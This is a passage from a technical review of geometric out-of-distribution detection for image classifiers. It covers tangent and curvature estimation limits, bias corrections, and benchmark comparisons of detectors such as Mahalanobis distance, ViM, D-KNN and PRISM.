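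Aamari and Levrard give a general version of the trade-off. If the neighbourhood has radius h and noise moves points off the surface by up to σ, their bound on the tangent error is proportional to the larger of h and σ/h for a flat fit, and to the larger of h² and σ/h for a quadratic fit. With σ = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the flat fit has an error of 0.1 at its best radius of 0.1, and the quadratic fit has an error of 0.05 at its best radius of 0.22. The quadratic fit therefore also improves the tangent estimate, because the detector can use a wider neighbourhood. These bounds may be pessimistic for noisy data. Aamari and Levrard suggest that other estimators, or cleaning the data first, could do better when the noise is large.

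A tilted tangent matters more for inputs farther from the training point. At a tangential distance of 1, a tilt of 11.5° gives an ID input a false residual of 0.2. The OOD input in the example that introduced the geometric view has a true residual of 0.2, so the tilt would erase the advantage of the tangent residual in that example.

### What the convergence rates imply in ten or more dimensions

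With few data, the neighbourhood has to be wide to contain enough points, and this may cause more error than noise does. Aamari and Levrard show that, for n noiseless training points on a d-dimensional surface, the best achievable tangent error shrinks like n^(−1/d) if the surface is only smooth enough for flat patches, and like n^(−2/d) if it is smooth enough for a quadratic fit. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some estimated direction is perpendicular to the true tangent space. The table ignores constants and sets n to 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

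| Dimension d | Flat fit, n^(−1/d) | Quadratic fit, n^(−2/d) | Extra data needed to halve the flat-fit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | about 1,000 times |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | about 1 billion times |

The individual errors are not predictions, because the constants depend on the surface. The last column doesn't depend on those constants, and it shows that collecting more data is not a realistic way to improve flat-fit tangents on a 30-dimensional surface. These are worst-case rates over all surfaces of a given smoothness, and a real dataset may be easier. If the data varies strongly in a few directions and only slightly in the rest, for example, a detector could get the important tangents right.

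Curvature is harder to estimate than tangents. On a d-dimensional surface smooth enough for a quadratic fit, the error in the curvature estimate shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of sample points. If the surface is smooth enough only for fitting flat patches, no method can estimate curvature reliably in the worst case, no matter how large n is.

These guarantees all assume a known minimum reach. Without one, Aamari and Levrard prove that every tangent estimator has an average error of at least 0.5 on some surface, for any number of samples. Two sheets can pass so close together that no amount of data is enough to determine which sheet a point belongs to. If the low reach that Koulakis and Seibold measured in deep layers is common in other networks, this limit would apply to feature-space detectors too.

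### Using the whole dataset to find tangents

Kohli and colleagues try to avoid the neighbourhood trade-off by using the global shape of the data. Their method, LEGO, links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting graph's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a quantity changes between linked points. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every data point, and in the low-frequency eigenvectors these numbers vary slowly across the dataset.

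Suppose noise has spread the data from a line of length 1 into a strip of width 0.1. A wave that varies across the strip must fit into that width, so its frequency is at least as high as that of the tenth wave along the strip. The nine lowest-frequency waves therefore vary only along the strip, and their gradients point along the original line even at points that noise has moved off it.

1. Compute the eigenvectors with the lowest frequencies, for example the first 100.
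2. Estimate the gradient of the first 20 or so at each point, by fitting a linear function to its neighbours' values.
3. Smooth these gradients by expressing them in terms of the 100 eigenvectors.
4. At each point, keep the d directions that best capture the smoothed gradients. These span the estimated tangent space.

In one demonstration on a wavy closed curve with uneven noise, LEGO and local PCA both used 14 neighbours, and the noise disturbed the local PCA tangents much more than LEGO's. Kohli and colleagues report that LEGO was also significantly more robust in their other experiments, and that its tangents improved boundary detection and estimates of local dimension. They did not present LEGO as an OOD detector.

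It is an open problem how many eigenvectors are enough for their gradients to span the tangent space everywhere. One of the convergence proofs assumes that the noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but collecting more photographs doesn't make each one less noisy. If the classes are disconnected, the lowest-frequency eigenvectors are constant within each class and their gradients are zero, so a user would need more eigenvectors or a separate run for each class.

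### Estimating curvature from two tangents

A natural way to measure curvature is to compare the tangent spaces at two nearby points x and y. If θ is the angle between them, the estimate is

2 sin(θ/2) / ‖x − y‖.

On a sphere of radius r, this quantity is exactly 1/r for any two points less than a quarter-turn apart. *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data* (Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore, 2025) averages it over the neighbours of x and calls the limit of this average, as the distances shrink to zero, the absolute variation curvature.

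Errors in the tangents can easily dominate this estimate. A flat plane has curvature 0, but if errors make the tangents at two points 0.1 apart differ by 5°, the estimate is 2 sin(2.5°)/0.1, or 0.87, which is the curvature of a sphere of radius 1.15. Halving the spacing to 0.05 doubles the false curvature to 1.74 unless the tangents also become more accurate, whereas with exact tangents the estimate would approach the true curvature as the points got closer.

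Averaging over neighbours doesn't help much, because angles are never negative and so the errors cannot cancel. The bias also grows with dimension, because the tangent can tilt in more directions. For an m-dimensional surface in m + 1 dimensions, if the estimated tangent at y is off by about s in each of the m directions and the tangent at x is exact, a true angle α appears as roughly √(α² + ms²). The table gives the resulting curvature estimates for points 0.1 apart and s = 2°.

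| Dimension m | Estimate on a unit sphere (true value 1) | Estimate on a flat surface (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 3.47 |

In 100 dimensions, the sphere and the flat surface look almost the same. The spread of the estimates also shrinks relative to their size as m grows, so they cluster tightly around the wrong value. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the chance of a naive estimate falling near the truth "could be near zero" in high dimensions. In their simulations on spheres of dimension 3, 5 and 10, neither the average nor the most common estimate was close to the true curvature in the higher dimensions.

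### Correcting the bias

Chen and colleagues correct the estimate by modelling its errors. When a surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it, a single normal vector describes each tangent space. They assume that the estimated normal vector scatters around the true one according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian for directions. From this they derive the exact distribution of the estimated angles, given the true angle and the amount of scatter. They then estimate the true angle as the one that makes the observed angles most likely. For noisy data they combine up to four such distributions.

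They tested the correction on spheres of dimension 3, 5, 10 and 12 with radius 1 or 2, and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true curvature in all cases, with a slight bias in some, while the naive estimates got steadily worse as dimension and noise increased.

These tests made the task easier than it would be on real data. To find the amount of scatter, Chen and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations on a sphere with the same dimension, radius, density and noise level as the one they were measuring. The correction therefore used the true radius, the quantity it was supposed to recover. For real data, they propose measuring the scatter on simulated flat surfaces instead, but leave this to future work.

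The experiments also needed a lot of data. The 3-dimensional sphere of radius 1 needed about 1,000 points, and the 12-dimensional sphere of radius 2 needed about 145 million, more than 100 times the size of the ImageNet-1K training set.

The biggest restriction is that the surface must have exactly one dimension fewer than the space around it. A 30-dimensional surface in a 512-dimensional feature space has 482 normal directions, so a single normal vector cannot describe its tangent space. Chen and colleagues name a matrix version of the von Mises–Fisher distribution that could replace the current one, but they have not derived the matching formulas.

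### Measured curvature of image patches and cells

In *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz (2021) measured scalar curvature, which compares the volume of a small ball on the surface with that of a ball in flat space. It is 2 everywhere on an ordinary unit sphere and 0 on a cylinder, because a cylinder can be unrolled without stretching. A second-order detector needs to correct for the cylinder's bend, so scalar curvature alone would not be enough. However, the method first estimates the second fundamental form, which such a detector uses, by running PCA on a neighbourhood and fitting each normal coordinate as a quadratic function of the tangent coordinates.

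With 10,000 points on a sphere, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true curvature for 90% of the points in three dimensions, 84% in five and 78% in seven. An alternative method based on the eigenvalues of a Laplacian did much worse. It estimated the curvature of the ordinary sphere at more than 3, and needed about 10 million points to reduce the error to 0.5. A Laplacian may therefore be useful for finding tangents, as in LEGO, but not for measuring curvature.

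Sritharan and colleagues measured the curvature of about 420,000 high-contrast patches of 3 by 3 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Earlier work had found that the densest regions of such patches form a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface, and had given a formula for it. The measured curvature did not match the curvature of the surface given by the formula. The method recovered the correct curvature from points placed exactly on that surface, so it did not cause the mismatch. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to those points, the results resembled those from the real patches. They also fitted a more flexible Klein bottle that lay closer to the data, but its curvature matched the measurements even less well.

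Noise made the measured curvature unrecognizable even in this nearly ideal case, where the surface is two-dimensional, its formula is known, and there are hundreds of thousands of samples. Using all of the roughly 130 million patches did not reveal the finer bends of the more flexible surface either.

Sritharan and colleagues also applied the method to measurements of gene activity in single cells, where no formula gives the true curvature. They reduced the data to between 8 and 11 dimensions and assumed surfaces of dimension 3 for human blood cells and mouse embryos, and 5 for mouse brain cells. The curvature was clearly nonzero in some regions, and the pattern stayed similar when they changed the assumed dimension by one.

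### Image surfaces with known coordinates

Koulakis and Seibold avoid most of the estimation problem by building image datasets with known coordinates. One set contains squares, ellipses and hearts at 16 sizes, 16 angles, 16 horizontal positions and 16 vertical positions. This gives 196,608 images of 4,096 pixels on three four-dimensional surfaces, one for each shape. Another set varies the viewpoint, size and rotation of 20 photographed objects. Since each image has known neighbours along each coordinate, the differences between neighbours give the tangents directly, and further differences give the curvature.

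On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid with known curvature, this method was much more accurate than that of Sritharan and colleagues, even though Koulakis and Seibold used the true curvature to tune the latter's neighbourhood size. Only Koulakis and Seibold's method is given the grid, so the comparison isn't meant to be fair, but it shows how much of the error comes from having scattered points instead of known coordinates.

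Even with a grid, curvature was hard to estimate on image surfaces. With the number of pixels fixed, making the steps between images smaller eventually made the estimates worse. Two images that differ by a tiny rotation differ mostly in how the computer rounds the shape's edge to whole pixels, and taking differences repeatedly amplifies this rounding error. Of the quantities mapped for a moving and rotating ellipse, curvature was the most sensitive. Smoothing the measurements across neighbouring images reduced the problem, but smoothing can also remove real bends in the surface.

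The approach works for up to four or five dimensions. Beyond that, the grid needs too many images: 16 values in each of 30 directions would take 10³⁶. In an experiment on fitting surfaces to scattered samples, Koulakis and Seibold left out the quadratic part of an existing method because 4,096 pixels were too many for it to be reliable. A second-order OOD detector on raw images would have the same problem.

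### Is a consistent ranking enough?

A defender of geometric detectors can reply that a detector doesn't need true values, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An estimate that is always double the true value gives the same AUROC. Kamkari and colleagues made a similar argument for their estimates of local dimension.

For curvature, the reply works if the bias is the same everywhere. In the formula √(α² + ms²), a larger true angle always gives a larger estimate when m and s are fixed. But in the table above, a flat 12-dimensional surface has an estimated curvature of 1.21, while a 3-dimensional unit sphere has 1.17. If classes differ in dimension, as Brown and colleagues found for images, the estimates can therefore rank a flat region above a curved one. Differences in noise or data density would have the same effect because they change s.

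A detector that subtracts a quadratic term also needs the size of the bend, and any error in it directly affects the score. The bias that Chen and colleagues describe comes from measuring an angle, which is never negative, so it does not carry over directly to the coefficients of the quadratic term. Sritharan and colleagues note that regression estimates these coefficients without bias. Random errors remain and accumulate over the normal directions. Errors of 0.01 in the bend along each of 482 normal directions combine, as a root sum of squares, to 0.22, which shifts the predicted position by 0.11 at a tangential distance of 1.

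The closest evidence on whether curvature estimates rank regions correctly comes from the cell data. The curvature at a point correlated with the curvature at its 250th nearest neighbour, with coefficients of 0.58 for blood cells, 0.18 for embryos and 0.38 for brain cells. After Sritharan and colleagues discarded 75% of the blood cells, the new confidence intervals contained the original estimate for 82% of the remaining cells. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but a bias that depends on local noise would be repeatable too. The torus is a better test because its curvature is known and ranges from positive to negative. On the torus, 88% of the intervals contained the true value, but the surface has only two dimensions. Chen and colleagues used spheres of up to 12 dimensions, but a sphere has the same curvature everywhere, so these can't test whether the corrected estimates rank regions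 correctly.

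## Which detectors work best under which kinds of shift

A detector with rough estimates of the geometry may still rank inputs well, and running it alongside other detectors can show whether it does. The comparison has to be made within one study, because the same detector can score very differently in two papers, as DiffPath did.

Most of the geometric detectors in the studies below measure an input's distance from a flat space that PCA fits to the training features of all classes or of one class. One study also includes kernel PCA, which fits a curved surface. None of the studies includes a detector that fits tangent spaces to an input's neighbours or corrects for curvature.

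### Twelve ImageNet classifiers

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tests detectors on twelve vision transformers that differ in size, training method and pretraining data. The ID set is ImageNet-1K, and the OOD sets are NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the five OOD sets. The last two columns show how much each detector's result depends on the classifier.

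| Detector | Average of 12 classifiers | Best classifier | Worst classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7 | 44.8 | 58.1 |
| Maximum logit | 53.0 | 29.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.1 | 30.1 | 50.0 |
| ViM | 38.2 | 25.0 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 25.3 | 45.7 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 36.0 | 27.1 | 45.4 |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled features | 35.3 | 25.3 | 45.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 26.9 | 44.9 |
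| Relative, normalised features | 36.1 | 26.9 | 44.6 |
| Relative, rescaled features | 35.8 | 26.9 | 44.8 |

The density detectors and ViM did much better than the two confidence scores. Some version of Mahalanobis distance was best on ten of the twelve classifiers, and ViM was best on the other two.

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice among Mahalanobis detectors. The average results of the six Mahalanobis detectors are within two points of each other, but each detector's results vary by about 20 points between classifiers. The ranking of the three views can also change with the classifier. On a large transformer pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 29.8%, better than the 34.3% for the nearest-neighbour distance. On another large transformer, the maximum logit had 65.9% and the nearest-neighbour distance had 35.9%. Classification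 accuracy was a poor guide to detection, since classifiers more than ten points apart in accuracy often detected OOD inputs equally well.

### What predicts whether Mahalanobis distance works

Janiak and colleagues found that the product of two numbers computed from the ID features predicts these differences. The first is the average local intrinsic dimension m, which they estimate from each input's 50 nearest neighbours. The second is the slope s of the within-class spectrum. To find it, they compute the covariance of the features around their own class means, sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A slope of −0.01 means each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before it.

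Across classifiers, FPR95 was lower when the product m·|s| was lower, where m is the local dimension of the features and |s| is the steepness of their spectrum. Features with a higher local dimension therefore need a flatter spectrum for the same performance. For example, if m doubles from 20 to 40, |s| must halve from 0.01 to 0.005 to keep the product the same.

The paper's intuitive explanation is that a richer local structure can tolerate looser class clusters, but the slope doesn't measure how tight the clusters are. Doubling every feature's offset from its class mean loosens the clusters but adds the same constant to every log-variance, so the slope stays the same.

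Their later analysis is more convincing. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the offset times a factor

W = Σ_i p_i/λ_i,

where p_i is the share of the squared offset that lies along direction i, and λ_i is the variance there. If all the variances are equal, W is the same for every input. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, W can be anything from 1 to 100, depending on the direction of the offset. This can spread out the scores of ID inputs until they overlap with those of OOD inputs.

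But for normally distributed features, the two factors cancel exactly, so the squared distance has the same distribution regardless of the spectrum. The spectrum's slope can matter only because real features are not normal, or because of where the OOD inputs fall.

Janiak and colleagues also try to improve the geometry by rescaling each feature vector:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

Dividing a vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every vector has length 1. With β = 0.5, lengths of 10 and 20 become 3.2 and 4.5, while a negative β moves them further apart. The best β varied widely between classifiers and OOD sets.

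To choose β without OOD data, they compute m·|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 and take the β at the most pronounced turning point. This point is often a maximum, even though classifiers with a lower product tended to detect OOD inputs better. They acknowledge that a relationship across classifiers need not hold within one, so the support for the rule is empirical. It beat both β = 0 and β = 1 on seven of the twelve classifiers, and its average FPR95 was 0.7 points below that of full normalisation. Its main advantage is avoiding normalisation where it does harm. On the large transformer mentioned above, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the rule kept it at 25.3%.

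### Near-OOD, mid-OOD and far-OOD

Janiak and colleagues' averages mix near-OOD and far-OOD sets. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* separates them. It compares 22 detectors on a fine-tuned vision transformer and on a convolutional network trained from scratch using three methods, with five runs of each. The ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet.

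The study sorts OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID set in the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. SVHN counts as mid-OOD for the CIFAR sets and as far-OOD for Tiny ImageNet. The study then uses statistical tests on the detectors' ranks to find a top group in each setting, made up of the best-ranked detector and those that don't differ significantly from it. The table lists detectors that often appear in these groups.

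| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | softmax and similar scores | softmax and similar scores |
| Near-OOD | energy, maximum logit | no consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | PCA residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares an input's features with the average features of each class. Liu and Qin's fDBD measures the input's distance to the decision boundaries, NNGuide combines a confidence score with similarity to the nearest training features, and pNML is another confidence score. So on the convolutional network, confidence scores worked best for near-OOD, and comparisons with the classes and training features became more useful as the shift grew. On the transformer, residuals worked best for mid-OOD and far-OOD.

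The study suggests that neural collapse explains this difference. In well-trained classifiers, each class's features tend to converge towards a single point, and these points tend to align with the class weights. On a measure where 0 is perfect alignment, the convolutional network scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformer 0.85 to 1.27. In a collapsed network, nearly all the structure is in the class averages and the boundaries between them, which CTM and fDBD use. A less collapsed network keeps more variation in other directions. Collapse and detector rankings correlated significantly in all four training settings, but the study treats this explanation as exploratory.

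It also uses eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network. On a second type of convolutional network, the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single detector did. But the shortlists contained about eight of the 22 detectors, and taking the best of eight is itself a big advantage. For mid-OOD, the average shortfall from the ideal choice was 3.56 for the strongest single detector, 1.38 for the best detector on a random shortlist of the same size, and 0.88 for the best on the predicted shortlist. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

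Projecting the features onto their leading principal components before scoring helped some detectors. On the convolutional network, using one projection for all classes improved plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and also tended to help CTM, fDBD and NNGuide. Projecting onto the predicted class's components made CTM worse on the convolutional network but gave GradNorm its largest gain on the transformer. Normalising the features improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but the normalised version rarely reached the top group. On the ImageNet models, normalised Mahalanobis distance won most often, which fits Janiak and colleagues' results.

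### When training removes the signal

Some detection failures are caused by how the classifier was trained. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. All the classes share the same staining and magnification, so these properties don't help tell the classes apart, and training doesn't push the network to represent them. A photograph of a street may then get features much like those of a tissue sample. They call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

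A linear model shows how feature-based detectors can miss an OOD input. Let an input be x = ya + s, where y is 1 or −1 for the two classes, a is the direction that separates them, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features Ax, and training penalises large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving classification, so the best A maps those directions to zero. If an OOD input differs from an ID input only in those directions, the two have identical features, and no detector that uses only the features can tell them apart.

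Real networks don't collapse completely. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially, on eight single-domain datasets. On six of them, it was 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. On the other two, photographs of waste and of rocks, which vary a lot within each class, it was about 13 and 62 times that number.

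The near-OOD inputs came from about a third of the classes, which were left out of training. The far-OOD inputs came from other datasets, such as MNIST, SVHN and chest X-rays. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the eight datasets, with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The last two columns are for a network trained with the proposed remedy, which uses a second network as a teacher.

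| Detector | Other domains | New classes, same domain | Other domains, with teacher | New classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 70.1 | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| ViM | 26.4 | 70.1 | 15.7 | 60.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 70.3 | 22.7 | 68.4 |
| Softmax | 51.3 | 73.0 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Energy | 52.7 | 73.9 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

On inputs from other domains, Mahalanobis distance and ViM made about half as many errors as the confidence scores. On new classes from the same domain, all five detectors performed poorly and scored within four points of each other without the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this near-OOD problem largely unsolved.

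Their theory suggests worse detection than they measured. They prove that under collapse, the scores of ID and OOD inputs have nearly the same distribution, meaning that moving the scores a short distance would turn one distribution into the other. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If ID scores lie between 0 and 0.001 and OOD scores between 0.002 and 0.003, the distributions are very close and the AUROC is 100%. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD inputs had larger components outside the class directions than ID inputs. This helps explain why Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies low-variance directions, and ViM, which isolates them, did best.

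The teacher is DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on varied images. Yang and colleagues take its features for each training image, remove the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict both the class and what remains of the features. The classifier doesn't need the teacher after training. DINOv2's own features, scored with Mahalanobis distance, worked very well on far-OOD inputs from other domains (FPR95 of 1.1%) but very badly on near-OOD inputs from new classes (81.2%).

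### When larger variation hides the signal

In a less severe case, the residual directions still carry a signal, but the main directions mask it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* measures the imbalance by dividing the variance in the main directions by the variance in the residual directions. On one network, this ratio was 28 for CIFAR-10 and 490 for CIFAR-100.

Suppose a typical ID input is 1 away from its neighbours in the main directions and 0.02 away in the residual directions, for a total distance of 1.0002. An OOD input with the same distance in the main directions but a residual distance of 0.1 has a total distance of only 1.005. The paper's detector, D-KNN, therefore uses ID data to standardise the distances in the two sets of directions before averaging them. If the residual distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01, a distance of 0.1 is eight standard deviations above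 average.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, D-KNN lowered FPR95 to 2.3%, from 31.3% with ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. Energy, a simple confidence score, had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same network and data, so D-KNN fixed a weakness of nearest-neighbour distance that Energy didn't have.

The gain also depends on the network. On a different network trained on CIFAR-100, separating the directions raised FPR95 from 1.6% to 5.5% on MNIST and from 17.5% to 25.1% on SVHN. Averaged over seven OOD sets, D-KNN still beat the nearest-neighbour distance on all three CIFAR-100 networks, by 6 to 10 points. On ImageNet, D-KNN's average FPR95 was 54.6%, compared with 57.1% for nearest neighbours. The paper describes this as the best average, but its table lists a lower one, 53.6%, for the feature-clipping method ReAct.

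ViM did well in Janiak and colleagues' comparison, but its average FPR95 on the first CIFAR-100 network was 86.2%, far worse than softmax's 58.7%. ViM uses a PCA residual, and how a detector measures that residual and combines it with other scores can matter as much as whether it uses one.

### Medical and industrial images

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 22 existing detectors on data other than the usual photographs. The medical data are tissue slides, endoscopy videos and brain scans, and the industrial data are inspection images of products such as almonds and wheat. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of these detectors and for PRISM, the paper's own detector.

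| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 |
| Energy | 70.1 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| PCA residual | 74.2 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| ViM | 85.2 | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

The confidence scores were not much better than chance on medical images. On wheat, the energy score had an AUROC of 26.1%, so it usually ranked OOD images as more in-distribution than wheat images. Krumpl and colleagues observe that several confidence detectors got worse in some settings on extreme OOD inputs, which these tests include. This may be the failure that Hein and colleagues predicted, in which a network becomes more confident far from its training data.

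Most detectors in the comparison use the last layer before the output, but the most informative layer depends on the data. An older Mahalanobis detector, which combines scores from several layers with weights tuned on OOD examples, reached 98.4% on the medical data but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

PRISM combines features from several layers instead of choosing one. It averages each selected layer's features over image positions, scales each average to length 1, and joins the results into one vector. PCA then keeps 512 directions. PRISM multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within these directions by the squared residual outside them.

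Multiplying the two parts of the score avoids having to choose a weight between them, because scaling either part by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. But an input with almost no residual then gets a low score even if it lies far from the classes within the flat space. This case may be rare, since adding the two parts performed slightly worse in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

When the detector's parts were tested separately, the distance within the flat space worked better on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 89.9% against 76.4% for the residual. On medical images, the residual worked better, with 95.7% against 91.4%. The medical OOD images therefore departed more clearly from the directions in which the training data vary, which is consistent with the geometric view. Varying the number of directions between 128 and 768 changed the full detector's average AUROC by less than half a point.

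### Sensor corruption and covariate shift

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* also treats blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-100 images as OOD and tests how well each detector separates them from clean ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the last column is the average over seven kinds of corruption.

| Detector | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Zoom blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
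| Softmax | 79.7 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 77.9 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.1 | 82.6 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4 | 83.5 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 84.2 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 71.7 |
| D-KNN | 94.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 87.7 |

Distances in feature space clearly beat softmax confidence. The paper's headline gain on Gaussian noise compares D-KNN with softmax, but the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance already reached 93.4%, and treating the residual directions separately added only 1.5 points. This weakens the case for using normal directions even on noise, where the argument for them is strongest.

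Subtler covariate shifts are much harder to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni et al., 2026) tested the nearest-neighbour distance on shifted versions of ImageNet. AUROC was 87.0% for corrupted images but 62.6% for artistic renditions such as drawings, 57.3% for AI-generated images and 51.5% for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. This comparison includes no confidence or residual detector, so it doesn't show which of the three views works best.

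A classifier trained on labelled examples from ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 could nevertheless tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 97.1%. Gabetni and colleagues' method did almost as well without labels for the shifted images, by training on a mixed set of shifted and unshifted ones. But it did not always transfer to other kinds of shift. After training on corrupted images, it reached only 56.8% on AI-generated ones. Gabetni and colleagues also found that the middle layers of a vision transformer separated covariate shifts better than the last layers, which mainly represent the image's class.

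Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag covariate-shifted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on a full-spectrum benchmark, which counts these images as in-distribution. Under that rule, sensitivity to noise causes false alarms. The best method in that comparison was ASH, which sets small features to zero and rescales the rest before computing a confidence score.

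The best way to reshape features depends on the kind of OOD input. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best reshaping under different assumptions about the features of OOD inputs. Suppressing small features, as ASH does, helps if these features often take extreme values. When the OOD data are noisy, clipping large features, as ReAct does, helps more.

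### Graph curvature predicts accuracy, not OOD inputs

Curvature of the features does appear in one study of distribution shift, but as a property of a whole network. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, link each ID image to its nearest neighbours of the same class in feature space. For each link between two images u and v, they compute the Ollivier–Ricci curvature

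κ(u, v) = 1 − W(μ_u, μ_v)/d(u, v).

Here μ_u spreads one unit of weight over the neighbours of u, d is the distance between u and v, and W is the average distance the weight has to move to turn μ_u into μ_v. If u and v have the same neighbours with the same weights, W is 0 and the curvature is 1. If W is 1.5 times d, the curvature is −0.5.

Among versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier saved during training, those with higher average curvature tended to be more accurate on shifted CIFAR images (rank correlation 0.68) and on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images (0.85). On the CIFAR images, accuracy correlated more strongly with two simpler measures, the length of the feature vectors (−0.91) and how unevenly the features spread over directions (0.93). All of these quantities change during training, so part of each correlation may reflect training time.

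Curvature was a poor guide for choosing which version of the model to deploy on the shifted CIFAR images. Selecting by curvature gave the version from epoch 60, which had 71.3% accuracy, while the best version, from epoch 199, had 89.8%. Selecting by a second measure, based on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, gave the version from epoch 199. That appears to be the end of training, so keeping the final version would have worked just as well. The curvature values also depend on how the graph is built, and changing the number of neighbours moved the average from 0.04 to −0.13.

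Networks with higher average curvature tend to classify shifted images more accurately. Average curvature is a single number for the whole network, so it cannot identify which inputs are out of distribution.

### The missing test of local tangent spaces

None of these studies tests local tangent residuals or a curvature correction, so their results provide little evidence about either. A poor result for a single flat space doesn't count against many local ones, because the local ones need not cover the gaps between classes. Guo and colleagues point out that features near the output form separate clusters for different classes, so the whole training set is not one manifold. ViM and PRISM did well with a single flat space, so their results aren't evidence for local tangent spaces.

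The closest evidence comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, which tests PCA reconstruction error as a detector. Measuring the error from the predicted class's own flat space, instead of a single flat space for all classes, improved the score in all 32 comparisons on the convolutional network and in 26 of 32 on the transformer. A flat space for each class is a coarse local tangent space, so this result supports fitting more than one tangent space. However, the detector joined the top group in only two more settings on each architecture, so it was still not regularly among the best.

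On the transformer, kernel PCA was in the top group for mid-OOD on three of the four ID sets. This is weaker evidence for curvature, because kernel PCA's curved surface may help by following bends in the data or only by separating clusters that a flat space would join.

Local PCA could be added to any of these comparisons without retraining a network. The most informative baselines would be the nearest-neighbour distance, a flat space for each class, and the same local detector with a quadratic term. If local PCA beat the per-class flat spaces, that would be evidence that local tangents help, and a further gain from the quadratic term would be evidence that curvature helps too. Medical images would be a good place to start, because the residual from a single flat space already works well there.

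## Is distance from the training data the right thing to detect?

Even an exact measurement of an input's distance from the data manifold may not answer the user's question. The user may want to know whether the input comes from another distribution, whether it lies off the manifold, or whether the model will label it wrongly. These questions can have different answers for the same input, as the table shows for an animal classifier.

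| Input | From another distribution? | Off the surface? | Wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in unusual lighting, labelled "dog" | yes | not in feature space, if the network ignores lighting | no |
| A camel whose features match a horse's | yes | not in feature space | yes |
| A dog photograph with a few black pixels, labelled "dog" | yes | in pixel space, but hardly in feature space | no |
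| An ordinary dog, labelled "cat" | no | no | yes |

Jaziri and colleagues give the example of black pixels that are clearly anomalous in an image but hardly change the network's features or output. A tangent residual computed on pixels could flag this harmless image, while one computed on features would probably accept it.

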